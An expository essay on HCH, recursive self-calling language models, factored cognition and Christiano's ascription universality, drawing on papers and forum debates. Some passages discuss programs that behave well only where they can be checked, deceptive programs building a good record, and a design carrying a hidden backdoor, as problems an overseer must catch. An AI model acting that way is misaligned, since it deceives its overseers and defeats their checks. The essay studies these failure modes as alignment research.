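In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved a theorem about a language model that can call itself. Each call opens a fresh context containing only a subtask, and only the model's answer returns to the parent context. This is much like weak HCH with a model in the person's place. Contexts waiting for a reply can be stored, so the limit that matters is S, the length of the longest single context. S may grow with n, the length of the question, and must be at least n so that a worker can read the question.

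Such a model can provably solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in 2^(O(S)) steps, where O(S) means at most some fixed multiple of S. A model that writes all its reasoning in one context of length S can perform at most about S² steps of computation. Ignoring constants, a context of 1,000 tokens allows at most about a million steps without calls, and something like 2^1,000 steps with them.

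The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a long tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few internal states. A fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, based on the current state and symbol. The tape may be far too long for any worker to read, but each worker only has to answer one small question about the machine's history, such as "What was in this cell after this many steps?"

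Suppose the tape begins 1, 0, 1 and the head starts at cell 1 and moves right, changing each 1 to a 0 and each 0 to a 1. A worker is asked what is in cell 1 after two steps. The worker first asks where the head was after one step. The reply is "cell 2", so the second step can't have changed cell 1, and the worker asks what cell 1 held after one step. A new worker gets that question and asks where the head was at the start. It was at cell 1, so this worker asks for the state and the symbol then, looks up the rule and replies "0".

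Each worker needs room for the original question, a step number, a cell number and a few short replies. Step numbers stay short even when the computation is enormous, since numbering 10^30 steps takes about thirty digits. Yang and colleagues also show that one small, fixed neural network can carry out all the workers' steps.

### Depth, repetition and reading

Every question leads back to an earlier step, so the chain of workers waiting for replies can be as long as the computation, which may mean exponentially many levels. The tree for the transit plans had only six levels below the root. Workers also repeat one another's questions. Without stored answers, each additional step can multiply the number of calls by about four, so twenty steps could need around a trillion calls. Storing each answer the first time it is found removes most of this repetition, and an exponentially long computation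 then needs only exponentially many calls. The basic model has no such store, though a designer could add one, as Ought suggested for meta-execution.

If the number of levels in a tree stays fixed as problems get larger, say at six, the tree can solve no more kinds of problem than one worker with a small notebook who periodically summarises her notes and throws the originals away. The tree may still solve them much faster. Yang and colleagues prove that no arrangement of prompts, tools and specialised assistants can beat simple calling and returning, as long as each worker's space has the same limit and the tools are not too powerful.

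The workers must also still read the evidence. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) gives exact limits for a family of tracking problems in which every item can change the answer. When w agents share N items, the work takes at least N/w sequential steps, and every agent must send at least one message. For example, 1,000 workers need at least 1,000 steps and 1,000 messages to find out whether an odd number of a million letters oppose the eastern line. Doubling the workforce halves the minimum number of steps but doubles the minimum number of messages.

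### Logic puzzles and small Go boards

Yang and colleagues tested recursive models on two kinds of problem. In satisfiability puzzles, the solver must decide whether any set of choices meets a list of conditions, such as "either Alice joins the project or Carol does not". The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on records of a standard search method. A worker assumes that Alice joins, simplifies the conditions and calls a copy of itself to solve the rest. If the copy returns "No", the worker assumes instead that Alice does not join.

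The trained model answered 98% of easy puzzles correctly, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which had more conditions than any in its training. Guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o, a much larger but older model, scored 70%, 55% and 49%. This comparison favours the recursive model, because GPT-4o received only a prompt and no training on the search records. With 100 puzzles at each level, 64% is clearly better than guessing, but the model still failed more than a third of the hard puzzles. Every worker saw the whole original puzzle as well as its own piece, so the test doesn't show what workers with a narrow view can do.

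The second experiment is a fairer comparison. The researchers trained three identical small networks on the same records of an exact search to decide whether the player to move on a 4×4 Go board can force a win. One network kept the whole transcript in view, another replaced each finished part with its result, and the third called copies of itself that each received only their own part of the search.

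| Measure | Whole transcript | Summarised transcript | Calls to copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the search record, familiar lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Reproduces the search record, longer searches | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Completes a valid search unaided with the right result | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Most text visible at once | 16,356 tokens | 595 tokens | 54 tokens |

The 38.5% score is respectable, since the longer searches used about 316 separate contexts on average, compared with 35 in training. But for the first two measures, the researchers supplied the correct text up to each point, which kept early mistakes from affecting later steps. Judging a procedure only by its verdicts can also be misleading. All three networks named the right winner at least 96% of the time, but the network with the whole transcript often did so through an invalid search.

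Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that seeing less can help because a model with the whole problem in view can learn shortcuts. Suppose it learns to evaluate nested sums such as "double 2, square the result, then add 0", and the last number in every training example is 0. The answer to the inner problem is then always the final answer, so the model can copy it and never learn to add. It will get every training example right but fail when asked to add 1. A worker who sees only "add 1 to 6" can't copy an answer from elsewhere in the problem. The researchers found that, given enough training data, isolation makes little difference on familiar problems but a large difference on longer ones.

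The argument assumes that the right answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem's description. This is true of adding 1 to 6, but it is doubtful for "How bad would it be for this family to move?", because the answer may depend on what has happened to their neighbours and what the city has promised them.

### How far HCH reaches

In 2020 Hubinger asked similar questions about HCH. Computer scientists sort problems into *complexity classes* by how the work grows with the input size n. A problem is in P if some program can solve it in a number of steps that grows like a power of n, such as n² or n³. It is in PSPACE if some program can solve it using memory that grows no faster than a power of n, however long that takes. EXP allows the number of steps to grow like 2 to a power of n, and R contains every yes-or-no problem that some program always answers eventually. Each class contains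 the ones before it.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* replaces the human with an idealised one who can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and assumes perfect training. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that would make the perfectly trained model answer correctly. Plain imitation of the human accesses only P. These are the claims for HCH:

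| Version | Class it accesses | The human's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH, first post | PSPACE | Carry out one step of the Turing machine and pass the whole tape to the next copy |
| Weak HCH, follow-up | EXP | Ask for the state or a single cell at an earlier step |
| Strong HCH | R | Link the cells with pointers and open only those near the head |

In the first strategy, the tape has to fit into a message, which limits the computation's memory. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* removes this limit by having copies ask about numbered steps, much as Yang, Srebro and Li did six years later. Pointers make the step numbers unnecessary. A copy sees a message for the current cell, with pointers to the cells on its left and right, and can perform one step by opening very few pointers.

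Hubinger's results are lower bounds, meaning that each version can do at least this much. The more recent theorems also give an upper bound. If every copy in weak HCH is an ordinary program whose working text grows no faster than a power of n, the tree can't solve problems outside EXP. Strong HCH can, because its pointers refer to stored material that no single copy has to hold.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real people. One reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that he could solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, although the general problem is hard, and that he could not multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and patience. The reader also found the proofs that simulate a Turing machine less convincing as analogies,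 because he did not expect HCH to work like that in practice.

Another reader argued that no machine we can build will solve problems outside P in general. If perfect HCH could solve them, the reader reasoned, then we can't build perfect HCH, and arguments that it is safe won't automatically apply to the machines we do build. Hubinger agreed with the gist, but replied that this only means we need guarantees that also hold for imperfectly trained models. That is a fair reply, but he did not supply those guarantees in that exchange.

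### Somebody has to know the program

All these proofs start with a program that somebody already has. The experiments also started with a known search method, and the models learned from records of it how to split problems. Another commenter on Hubinger's post gave the example of wind turbines, where a fast way to calculate a design's efficiency may exist long before anyone thinks of it. Similarly, a program that prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs almost instantly, but mathematicians needed centuries to find a proof.

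If someone had a program that simulated the official reflecting for a century in her ideal environment, workers with pointers to the data about her brain could answer questions like "What was this simulated cell doing at step 4,000,000?", and the worker at the top would eventually learn her verdict on the eastern line. Oddly, the tree would then match idealised judgement exactly, so premise 2 would be true.

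But it would be true for a disappointing reason, since the workers would contribute only arithmetic. Copies of any other careful person would do just as well as the official's, and the workers might never discover that the question was about tenants. Nobody has such a program, and HCH was supposed to make one unnecessary by letting the official find useful subquestions herself. The theorems give no reason to think that she would find them. They also assume that every worker gets every step right, which real workers won't.

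### When one set of beliefs dominates another

A team that can run any program may still not understand what the program has learned. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of old contracts to recognise firms that are about to go bankrupt, and it recommends plan A because the builder of plan B looks like one of them. The workers in the official's tree could run the model step by step and reproduce its recommendation without learning about the bankruptcy risk. They would have no way to distinguish this model from one that recommended plan A for a bad reason.

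Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* is an attempt to define what the tree would need. A *universal* system knows at least as much as any computation of comparable or smaller size. He gives his version the awkward name "ascription universality", partly to signal that it is preliminary. It relies on a way of comparing two sets of beliefs, which he calls *epistemic dominance*. The first set of beliefs, E1, dominates the second, E2, if

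E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

for every X and every suitable Φ. The symbols have these meanings:

- X is any quantity that has an upper and a lower limit. For example, X could be 1 if the eastern line opens on time and 0 if it doesn't.
- E1[X] is the tree's estimate of X, and E2[X] is the program's.
- E is the expectation of a judge, the person who has to decide which of them to trust.
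- Φ(E1, E2) is some fact about the two sets of beliefs that the judge might learn. It has to be simple to state, and she must be able to confirm it by checking a limited number of estimates to limited precision.
- The vertical bar means "given that".

If the tree dominates the program, then whatever the judge learns about the two sets of beliefs, her own estimate of X should equal what she expects the tree's estimate to be. Say she learns that the tree gives the line a 70% chance of opening on time and the program gives it 40%. If the tree dominates, her own estimate must be 70% too, so she ignores the program's figure. If hearing "40%" would pull her down to 60%, the tree does not dominate, because she suspects that the program's estimate reflects something the tree's leaves out.

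Christiano did not require the tree to be more accurate about everything, because no system could be. Even learning a true fact will make some estimates worse. Evidence that the builder's last three projects were late should lower the tree's estimate of the chance that this one will finish on time, even though it may do so. A judge may also trust only one of two systems that give identical answers, if that one did careful work and the other contains a lucky guess.

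No fixed system can dominate every program, since there is always a more sophisticated one. Christiano therefore uses a family of systems A[C], where A's resources depend on the program C it has to match. For HCH, he hopes that a tree with a budget of kn would dominate a tree with a budget of n, for some constant k > 1. In a more practical version, A can also inspect C while it works. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs A[C] states when asked dominate any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to C.

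### Learning what Bob's eyes reveal

Christiano's simplest example is a program that searches for rules that correctly answer old questions, then uses them to answer new ones. It might find the rules of poker and the rule "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". If the workers in the tree can see the old questions and answers, together they can work out whether to believe the rule about Bob.

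Let the rule be that Bob's eyes twitch on 80% of his bluffs and 20% of his honest bets, and let the alternative be that twitching has nothing to do with bluffing and happens half the time. Bob bluffs on half his hands. The tree starts with 10% confidence in the rule. It then follows the program's deductions through twenty old hands and finds that the twitching gave the right answer in sixteen. The rule makes this record about 47 times as likely as the alternative does:

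(0.8^16 × 0.2^4) / 0.5^20 ≈ 47

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the rule rise from 1:9 to about 47:9, so the tree is now 84% confident. When Bob's eyes twitch on a new hand, it follows the same deduction as the program and combines the two possibilities:

0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75

The program assumes the rule is true and gives an 80% chance that Bob is bluffing. The tree gives 75%. A judge who heard both figures should prefer the tree's, because it accounts for everything the program worked out and for the remaining doubt about the rule.

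Other programs are harder to match, such as one that predicts what happens in a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The tree has to search for "bridging" hypotheses that connect patterns of atoms with facts about people, and test them against its existing knowledge.

Christiano's most difficult example is a program that fills in a large table of numbers by a mathematical rule and reads its forecast from one corner. The forecasts keep coming true, so the tree can easily learn that the corner entry is reliable. But the other entries may also contain accurate information about things the table doesn't name, perhaps including which firms are about to fail. To use that information, the tree has to work out what each row stands for. Christiano hopes the right interpretation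 would stand out because it would explain both why the table follows its rule and why its forecasts succeed. He calls this speculative. He worries much more about opaque programs that "just work" than about programs that design other programs, because with the latter the tree can at least learn why the designer trusted its design.

A tree could dominate C, the simulated century of reflection, without tracking it. Tracking would require the tree always to give the same verdict as the official's reflection. A tree that dominated C could disagree with it, and a judge who learned of the disagreement would side with the tree. For forecasts, that may be better than tracking. For "Would building the line be wrong?", it is unclear what X should be if there is no independent moral fact. X could be the verdict of one randomly chosen reflection, with 1 for "not wrong". A tree that estimated 0.6 would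 then be estimating that 60% of the official's possible reflections would conclude "not wrong". But Christiano warns that the definition of dominance becomes tricky when X depends on the beliefs that the judge is comparing.

### What does a program believe?

The definition covers any beliefs that one could reasonably attribute to a program, though Christiano admits that he can't say exactly what is reasonable. He gives several ways to attribute beliefs. We can ask the program questions and take its answers at face value. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. Or we can say that a program "knows" a number is prime if it outputs 1 and would have output 0 had the number been composite. His informal test is that interpreting the program must not involve doing the hard computation ourselves.

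A reader objected that a program's outputs never determine its beliefs unless we first decide in what ways it is irrational, so we are prescribing beliefs to the program rather than discovering them. Christiano answered that he doesn't need to find a program's true beliefs, because the tree has to match every reasonable interpretation. Silly interpretations do no harm because the beliefs they attribute are easy to dominate. For example, we could say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what pleases God, but nothing in its work would make those beliefs accurate. This reply deals with the silly interpretations, but it still needs a way to distinguish beliefs found in a program from beliefs the interpreter has added.

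Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, understands the definition as a formal version of honesty, in which a system's stated beliefs are as informative as any others we could attribute to it. This reading is hard to apply to a finished model, which may contain only the results of earlier reasoning. If the training process had searched for answers that mislead the official and stored them in a list, we would hardly say that the list believes anything. Christiano addresses a related worry, that someone might search through many programs for one that fools the tree, by counting the whole selection process as part of C. If we do the same here, the tree has to understand how the list was made, which could take far more work than checking the list.

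### Whose trust?

Dominance also depends on the judge. If she knows something that the tree doesn't, the equation fails, even if it's only a random number she has just thought of. A reader suggested a weaker condition, that once the judge has heard the tree's estimate of X, learning more about the two sets of beliefs shouldn't change her mind. Christiano showed that this doesn't solve the problem.

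His counterexample can be restated with the transit plans. Suppose the mayor has secretly chosen plan B, and the judge knows this but the workers in the tree don't. The tree estimates 40,000 daily riders under plan A and 60,000 under plan B. Asked how many riders the chosen plan will have, it answers 50,000. When the judge then learns the tree's separate estimate for plan B, she changes her answer to 60,000. The tree therefore fails the weaker condition as well, even though its only fault is that its workers don't know the mayor's choice.

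Different people may therefore reach different conclusions about the same tree. The official may reasonably find that a tree of her own copies dominates some program, while a tenant who knows how the landlords on her street behave does not. Christiano compares this to how engineers at Google may conclude that their product serves its users well even though the users disagree. He would prefer a definition based on *justified* belief, which would not depend on a particular judge, but philosophers have long worked on that notion without producing a version he could use.

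### Programs that earn trust

A good record is weak evidence against the possibility that a program behaves well only when someone can check. Suppose the official thinks a forecasting program is nine times as likely to be accurate everywhere as to be accurate only where she can check. She then checks a thousand forecasts and finds them all right. She would expect this result in either case, so the odds are still nine to one. If her answer depends on twenty such programs and the risks are independent, the chance that all twenty are accurate everywhere is only about 12% (0.9^20).

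A program that is wrong where nobody can check is not necessarily disastrous, but it is dangerous if it is deceptive and its good record is a means to some other goal. The poker method would not catch a deceptive program, because the method tests rules against past data, which the program has made sure to get right. The tree would have to find out what is happening inside the program.

Ascription universality would require that. In one of Christiano's examples, a program proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If an attacker could use the backdoor, A[C] must know about it. The definition describes the overseer that the official would want, but it doesn't show how to build one. It also guarantees only that the judge won't *expect* the program to fool the tree. A program could still do so by relying on an assumption that the tree considers silly but that turns out to be true.

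Christiano doubts that ordinary people in an unrestricted tree would be universal. He does not think idealised forms of debate, max-HCH, or an HCH that receives the best possible advice would work with an "open-ended human policy", meaning people who respond to whatever text they receive. Sufficiently complicated inputs would probably make these people behave badly. He would restrict what each person reads, as in low-bandwidth oversight, while leaving the team able to reason about anything.

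This remedy conflicts with the definition of universality, because narrow workers lack some of what an ordinary judge knows, so she can't regard their tree as universal. Christiano suggests evaluating the tree from the viewpoint of a judge who lacks that knowledge too. He compares this to hearing that you would expect an AI to do well if you knew little chemistry. That should reassure you about most things, but not about chemical accidents.

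## Whether human reasoning can be divided into small pieces

If each member of a team may read only a little, the team can reason about a problem only if someone finds a way to divide the reasoning into pieces that small. The theorems about recursive models assume that someone already has such a method. For the transit plans, the official and her copies would have to find the pieces themselves, and critics have doubted since at least 2018 that people can do this for the most important thinking.

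### Strong and weak factored cognition

*Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that workers who each see only a small, self-contained part of a problem can do complex thinking together. In its strong form, the hypothesis covers every cognitive task, so a single exception would refute it. It implies that a large enough team of people who each think for a few minutes could work out anything one person could work out by thinking for years.

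Iterated amplification needs only a weaker assumption, that at every stage a person with several copies of the current model can do at least a little better than the model alone. The pieces can grow as the model improves. An early subquestion might be "What does a kilometre of tram track cost?", and by the thirtieth round it might be "Design a timetable for plan A." If a team of novices failed at timetables, that would be evidence against the strong form, but it would show little about whether a person with a very good assistant can do better than the assistant alone.

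Assistance that helps "at least a little" at every stage leads to unlimited improvement only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. If each round raises some measure of ability by 10%, fifty rounds multiply it by about 117. But if the gain is 10% in the first round and then halves each time, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, even though every round still helps.

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a network that plays slightly better Go the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then let it run for another 200, and so on. If the original network would have stopped improving at some point, the chain stops there too, because the training doesn't use wins or losses, which could push it further. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do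 better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time.

The weak form is enough for a model to keep getting more capable, but tracking idealised judgement requires more. The official's team could get a little better at forecasting costs in every round without getting any better at judging evictions. For the model to track her idealised judgement, assistance has to keep improving the abilities she would use in her long reflection, including the moral ones.

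### Ideas that no single worker understands

Yudkowsky's main example is *Hessian-free optimisation*, a mathematical method for training neural networks. Training a network means adjusting a great many numbers, and it helps to know how changing each number alters the effect of changing every other. For a network with a million numbers, a table of these effects would have a million million entries. Hessian-free optimisation gets much of the benefit of the table without writing it out. Yudkowsky chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. One can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, but he knew of nothing similar that would explain this method well enough for someone to build with it.

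He then imagines workers who know arithmetic, are bright enough to reach algebra by the evening, and stop work for good after one day. The only way he can see for any number of them to invent Hessian-free optimisation is to carry out the steps of a program that does the thinking, without any of them understanding it.

This would be a problem for their values as well as their abilities. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. Yudkowsky points out that this person has no way to make the room order the dish she would like. Similarly, the official's copies may all care about the tenants, but their concern can't influence a plan if none of them understands how it affects tenants.

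Christiano replied that he had never relied on good parts adding up to a good whole. He thinks harmful aims come from specific optimisation pressures, and he hopes to start with agents free of those pressures and combine the agents without adding any such pressure. As for ability, he thought that people with moderate training could probably learn to break up a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without becoming "human transistors", and that good demonstrations would arrive within one or two years. They had not arrived two years later, when a reader asked about them. Christiano reported reasonable progress on some easier physics problems, but said it had been much slower than he had hoped. The missed forecast should lower our confidence in the intuition behind it, though it doesn't show that the task is impossible.

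How much time each worker has may be decisive. A commenter in the same discussion found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, or about 190 years in total, could match one scientist working for a week. If it takes two days to absorb what earlier workers have found, someone with a week has five days left to add to it, but someone with ten minutes can't catch up. Adding more workers doesn't help, because each needs the same two days.

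Christiano answered that nobody has to catch up if the workers divide the knowledge as well as the labour. One worker can handle a constraint A and another a constraint B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both" without knowing either in detail. He claims that anything people can formalise can be divided this way, and that intuition is mainly a faster way to reach the same conclusions. This is persuasive for checking a proof, where each line follows from a few earlier ones, but less so for discovering one, because somebody first has to notice that A and B are related.

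Wei Dai raised the problem of discovery in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a contest in which Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Dai described thinking about a problem for hours or years until a solution appears as if from nowhere. The brain has presumably been building and testing ways to frame the problem, but the thinker can't observe this process and so can't hand parts of it to assistants.

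Christiano replied that a team can search for the solution, and that training can shorten the search, as it does for AlphaZero. Suppose the solution consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, so there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. The team first solves problems with ten choices, which have 1,024 combinations, and trains a model on the results to estimate how promising a partial solution is. If the estimates were perfect, the team would need only forty of them to solve the longer problem, two for each choice. In practice, the search would take somewhere between forty steps and a million.

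Dai objected that what a model learns on short problems may not take this convenient form. The model might learn to jump directly to good guesses, for instance, which would give the team no information about half-finished solutions to longer problems. The participant who had worked out the search scheme wasn't sure it fully solved the problem either.

Search also needs a way to recognise success. Engineers who stumble on a new optimisation method can run it and see whether it is faster. The official's insight might be that she should think of the evictions as a broken promise rather than a drawback. A team could generate that thought among thousands of others, but they could not run a test to find out that it was the important one.

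### The translator

Dai's other objection concerns skills that people have but can't explain. Suppose the person in charge of the team translates between two languages better than any machine, and the developers want a system at least as good as that person. For safety, they let each worker see only a few words at a time.

A translator who reads the French sentence *Il a posé un lapin à sa collègue* knows at once that a man failed to turn up to meet his colleague. Workers who see it two words at a time learn only that he put something down and that a rabbit and a colleague were involved. A dictionary of idioms would help them translate this sentence, but much of the translator's skill isn't in any dictionary. She can tell that one phrase sounds slightly old-fashioned and another a little cold, but this knowledge is in the connections in her brain, and she can use it only by reading whole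 sentences.

A machine translator can learn from millions of pairs of sentences. The only way Dai could think of for the divided team to match it was to imitate the machine's calculations one at a time. The expert would then be doing the job of an artificial neuron, and her knowledge of the two languages would make no difference.

Christiano suggested that the team could work more like linguists. One worker might ask for sentences in a database that use a similar construction, another might ask what the construction could mean in this context, and a third might test whether a proposed meaning fits the other examples. He admitted that this becomes very complicated.

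His more general reply was that most skills don't have to survive, only a sufficient core of abilities from which the team can eventually acquire the others. *Universality and security amplification* already allows for a team that loses its knowledge of French and has to rely on outside sources. The translator learned French from evidence, and a team that kept her basic ability to learn could do the same. The test for any skill is whether a person who had never learned it could still reach good answers in the end.

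That works fairly well for French, but relearning a language in fragments would be extremely slow, and a rival developer who trained directly on sentence pairs would have a good translator much sooner. In the prize discussion, Dai concluded that a developer could divide reasoning into small pieces or get the best performance, but apparently not both. Christiano answered that he was trying to match particular reinforcement learning methods, and that learning from human experts was a separate problem with its own dangers.

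Dai then applied the translator example to helpfulness, in a post that won half of the prize money. To help someone, a person forms an impression of them, works out what they mean, and weighs the request against other things they care about, mostly without being able to explain how. Workers who see only fragments may take requests too literally. For example, if the official asks for the plan that will produce the fewest complaints from tenants along the route, they might recommend evicting the tenants first so that fewer are left to complain.

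Christiano regards most errors of this kind as failures of competence. He hopes the user can correct the system as long as it doesn't hide what it is doing or resist correction. The team could also try to relearn helpfulness from people outside it, as it would relearn French. Dai saw a dilemma in this, because showing those people long and complicated material may mislead or corrupt them, but showing them only fragments won't give the team the knowledge it needs.

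The reply about a sufficient core seems weakest for the official's own values. A team that loses its knowledge of French can relearn it from millions of speakers, but if cutting one family's story into pieces destroys her response to the whole, the team has no other source for that response. It could give the whole letter to a copy of her, but then at least one worker is no longer reading in small pieces. A defender could say that long reflection might change her response anyway, so the team needs only the more basic attitudes from which her considered view would develop. That may be right, but nobody has identified those attitudes, and a team that started from the wrong ones would reach a considered view that wasn't hers.

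### What offices and companies suggest

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who had worked at several startups, argued in 2022 that anyone who has worked in a sizeable company already knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual problems. Assembly lines and competitive markets divide production well, but people found those divisions long ago. Good ways to split a new problem are rare and valuable, and a plan for aligning AI needs them for a very long list of new problems.

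An engineer who agreed with him described designing complicated devices in teams of ten. The team did better than any one member could have, but only because they constantly explained things to one another and ended up with largely the same understanding. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have wrecked the project. The eastern line could easily have the same problem. A slightly tighter curve might spare thirty of the forty homes and add eight seconds to each train's journey. The worker studying the homes doesn't know that the timetable has eight seconds to spare, and the worker studying the timetable has no reason to mention it.

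Dai was sceptical of HCH, but thought that the comparison with companies was weak evidence against it. Economists' explanations of why organisations are inefficient mostly assume that people want different things. An employee may take credit for a colleague's work or hide a mistake, but copies of one person have much less reason to. When coordination is difficult only because it takes a lot of work, HCH has unlimited labour to do it.

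Rohin Shah made the related point that because one model fills every position in the team, developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to teach its methods to each new employee. He also noted that a hundred rounds with two subquestions each would approximate a team of 2^100 members, which might be able to use strategies that no human organisation has tried.

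Wentworth accepted the point about reusable methods, but said that if success depends on them, they should be central to the proposals and researchers should be testing them on people. He was not persuaded that the size of the team would help, since organisations usually get worse as they grow. He also denied that selfishness is the main problem. He said that most bureaucrats are trying to help, and that the startups he knew, with about twenty people who broadly shared a goal, still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

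Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. After that, they spent much less time negotiating. They had trusted each other from the start, but they needed the price to judge how much an outing would burden the others.

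Several of Wentworth's mechanisms matter much less when the workers are copies who share a purpose. Office politics is the clearest example. Duplicated work also matters little in HCH, where labour is free, though it matters in training, where somebody pays for the computation. Designers would still need something like prices, because copies of the official don't know how much work their requests create for one another. The budgets in meta-execution could convey some of that information.

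Wentworth also worried that the person at the top will fail to convey what she wants, and that nobody below can correct this. Copies help with this more than he allows, because a copy of the official is less likely to misread her than any employee would be, and in strong HCH the copy can ask her what she meant. But if she hasn't yet worked out what she wants to know, a copy made that morning won't have worked it out either.

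His point about expertise is harder to answer. Suppose one copy has studied the ground under the eastern line and says a tunnel would be safe, while another says it would flood. The top copy knows no geology. She can ask a third copy to judge between them, but then she has to decide whether to trust that one. Shared values don't help, because both copies are honest and one is wrong. Consulting more copies helps if the disagreement depends on something small that she can check, such as whether someone misread a measurement. But if it depends on an experienced geologist's feel for clay, adding more levels of copies leaves her with the same difficulty.

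Abundant labour doesn't remove the difficulty of finding a good split, either. The team can try thousands of ways of dividing the transit question, and a defender of HCH suggested that it could spend over 99% of its effort on rival teams and mutual criticism, as a scientific community might. But somebody still has to recognise which division kept the important connections. They could tell by checking the answer if the problem had a checkable one, but the official's question doesn't, so Wentworth's objection is most serious there.

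Wentworth's evidence, though, is mostly about people who weren't copies of one another and had no trained assistants. He expected a small team of copies of himself to do much better than he could alone. He added that most people probably expect an organisation of copies of themselves to work better than existing ones, and that most of them are probably wrong.

### The hardest exercise in the book

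A demanding test of these arguments is whether a group of people could solve the hardest exercise at the back of a good textbook on a subject none of them knows. Each person would work for only a few minutes and never return for a second turn. They could look things up in the book, but nobody would have time to read it. At two pages per ten-minute turn, reading 500 pages once would take 250 people.

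Finding the right subquestion can be harder than answering it. A person asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves, may have no idea how to begin if they have just learned the definition. But many people could answer this subquestion in ten minutes: "Given any finite list of primes, can you find a number above 1 that none of them divides?" They can multiply all the primes on the list together and add 1. For 2, 3, 5 and 7 this gives 211, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the four. Any prime that divides the new number must be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

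The problem can be divided into parts here, but most of the difficulty was in thinking of the subquestion. Workers who don't see it could guess. Suppose a hard proof needs six steps, and each step has fifty plausible subquestions, only one of them useful. A team that recognises the useful one each time has to consider at most 300 subquestions, while a team that can't tell until the end whether it chose well might have to try more than 15 billion sequences (50^6). A student who has worked through the earlier exercises can solve the last one largely because she has learned which steps look promising.

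In iterated amplification, the trained model could learn this too. A trial with only people lacks this learning because each newcomer starts from nothing, which makes the trial harder than the method itself. One researcher who thought amplification might still work did not expect a small group of people to pass the textbook test without extra techniques, such as storing and reusing successful ways of splitting problems. He doubted that Ought had expected it either. Ought chose tests whose success would support a safety argument, so failing them would not show that factored cognition is impossible.

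Passing the test would be impressive evidence for something close to the strong hypothesis, because it would show that people can rebuild expertise in fragments from a written source. Failing would count against the strong hypothesis for teams of that size, but much less against the weak one. However, if amplification succeeds only because the model has developed an intuition for which steps are promising, that intuition is another skill that nobody can identify by reading the subquestions.

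### Why AI companies took another route

In 2026 Dai considered what the recent history of AI implies for iterated amplification. Companies had trained language models on nearly everything people have written, yet they were improving them mainly through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as mathematics solutions and code. Dai had the impression that the models didn't reason well enough for iterated amplification to raise their abilities without limit. He wondered whether the fault lay in the models, in human reasoning, or in reasoning as such. If it lies in the models, better ones may remove it. If it lies in human reasoning, HCH could never have worked. If it lies in reasoning as such, no thinker of any kind can improve without limit just by repeating the process.

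The companies' choice is weak evidence for any of the three. When a program can mark the answers, a developer has little reason to use a more roundabout method, even one that would also work. Christiano designed amplification for questions whose answers no program can mark, like the one about the transit plans.

One reply to Dai was that the models certainly have a deficiency, but that it can be fixed, and that amplification hasn't entirely lost. Much of the progress comes from letting a model work on a problem for a long time and then training it to reach the answer more quickly, which resembles amplification followed by distillation. This supports only part of the proposal, because a model that thinks for longer with the whole problem in view isn't dividing it among workers who see small pieces, and it relies on an outside check to determine when it has succeeded. Another participant thought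 that the many checkable examples on the internet could teach a model to search about as well as people do, and somewhat better with practice, but that this approach has limits too.

According to the same reply to Dai, HCH is instead limited mainly by missing evidence, which thought cannot replace. Observing something often takes far less effort than working it out, and in chaotic systems no amount of thinking is enough. If small errors in measuring the weather double every two days, keeping forecasts accurate for another week requires measurements about eleven times as precise. A billion more workers could not produce those measurements by reasoning about the old ones.

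This seriously limits what HCH could do, but it doesn't by itself distinguish HCH from idealised judgement, because a person who reflected for a thousand years with the same measurements couldn't forecast the weather either. The two differ if the ideal environment lets her gather new evidence while the tree can use only what it was given.

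## How errors and distorted values spread through a large tree

Even a team that knows exactly how to divide a problem still has to get the pieces right. Suppose the official's verdict on the transit plans depends on 100 steps that must all succeed, and a worker gets each step right 99% of the time. The whole then succeeds only about 37% of the time:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Now give each step to three copies who work separately, and take the majority's answer. A step fails only if at least two of the three are wrong, and the whole succeeds about 97% of the time:

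0.99^3 + 3 × 0.99^2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

0.9997^100 ≈ 0.97

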